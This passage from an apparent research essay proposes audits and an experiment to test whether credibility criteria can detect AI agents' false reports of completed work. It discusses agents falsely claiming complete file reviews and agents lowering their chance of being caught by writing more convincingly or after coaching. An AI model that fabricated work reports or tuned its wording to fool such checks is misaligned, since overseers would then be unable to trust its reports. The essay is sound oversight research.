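Audits need to be large when false reports are rare. At a base rate of 2%, only 60 of the 6,920 unflagged reports are false, and a random sample of 100 has a 42% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 500 would contain about four on average but could easily contain two or seven, and the detector's estimated sensitivity would be 83% with two and 59% with seven. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where the estimated sensitivity rises from 77% to 87% if one missed cancer is found instead of two. At a base rate of 36%, a sample of 100 would contain about 19 false reports, which is enough for a rough estimate.

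Random checks are also harder to game, because an agent's chance of being caught doesn't depend on how it words its report. If a training process checks only suspicious reports, an agent can lower that chance by writing more convincingly. The developer also has to repeat the audits when the model or the work changes, because the base rate and the detector's accuracy may change too.

### A fair test of the criteria

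Every calculation for credibility criteria uses a borrowed figure of 70%, which only an experiment on agents' reports could replace. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are concerned with strategic deception, where the right label depends on what the model is trying to do. Researchers testing for false work reports can avoid much of this difficulty by taking the labels from execution records.

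OverclaimBench already contains repeated runs of the same model on the same job. From these runs, researchers could match a false claim of a complete review with a true one. Because both reports would share the topic, the model's style and the claim of completion, a detector couldn't succeed by recognising impossible tasks or words such as "successfully".

Counting a report as true would require a stricter standard than reading one line per file. Smyth and colleagues found that only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line, so the researchers might need extra runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not access every file in any run and would have to be excluded unless it did better in new runs. Reports that only omit information should form a separate group because they contain no false claim to match.

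Two trained raters would score each report independently, without seeing the record, the model's name or the share of reports that are false. Longer reports have more room for details and complications, so the researchers should match reports by length, or have agents write to a fixed length in part of the experiment. The criteria would be worth using only if they separated true from false reports better than both length alone and a word-counting detector like Advani's.

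Researchers would then have to set a cut-off on some of the reports and test it on others. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of recent studies reporting accuracy had instead looked for the best separation of lies from truths in a single dataset.

The test reports should also come from different models and different kinds of work. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* attributes the lack of firm cut-offs for people to differences between speakers and situations. Agents' reports could vary in a similar way with the model and its instructions. Xu and colleagues ran their tasks with a neutral prompt, one that pressed the agent to finish and one that asked for honesty. On two of their three models, MCAIR did worse on the honesty prompt when its training data left that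 prompt out.

The last part of the experiment would test coaching. Researchers could pause each agent after it finished the work but before it wrote its report, then make two copies. One copy would report as usual, and the other would first read the criteria with examples of how to meet them. Both copies would have the same work record. The researchers would still have to label their reports separately, because an agent told that admitted gaps sound credible might admit that it skipped the tests, which would make its report honest. They should also compare coached false reports with uncoached true ones, which the blackboard experiment did not do.

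The experiment would have to be larger than most of those on people, such as the blackboard experiment, which had 180 participants. Suppose the criteria separate honest and fabricated reports by 0.74 standard deviations without coaching, the corrected estimate for human accounts, and coaching halves that gap. Researchers would then need about 230 reports in each of the four groups, or 920 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, though pairing the copies could reduce the number. Agents can produce reports with little effort, so the main constraint would be the raters' time.
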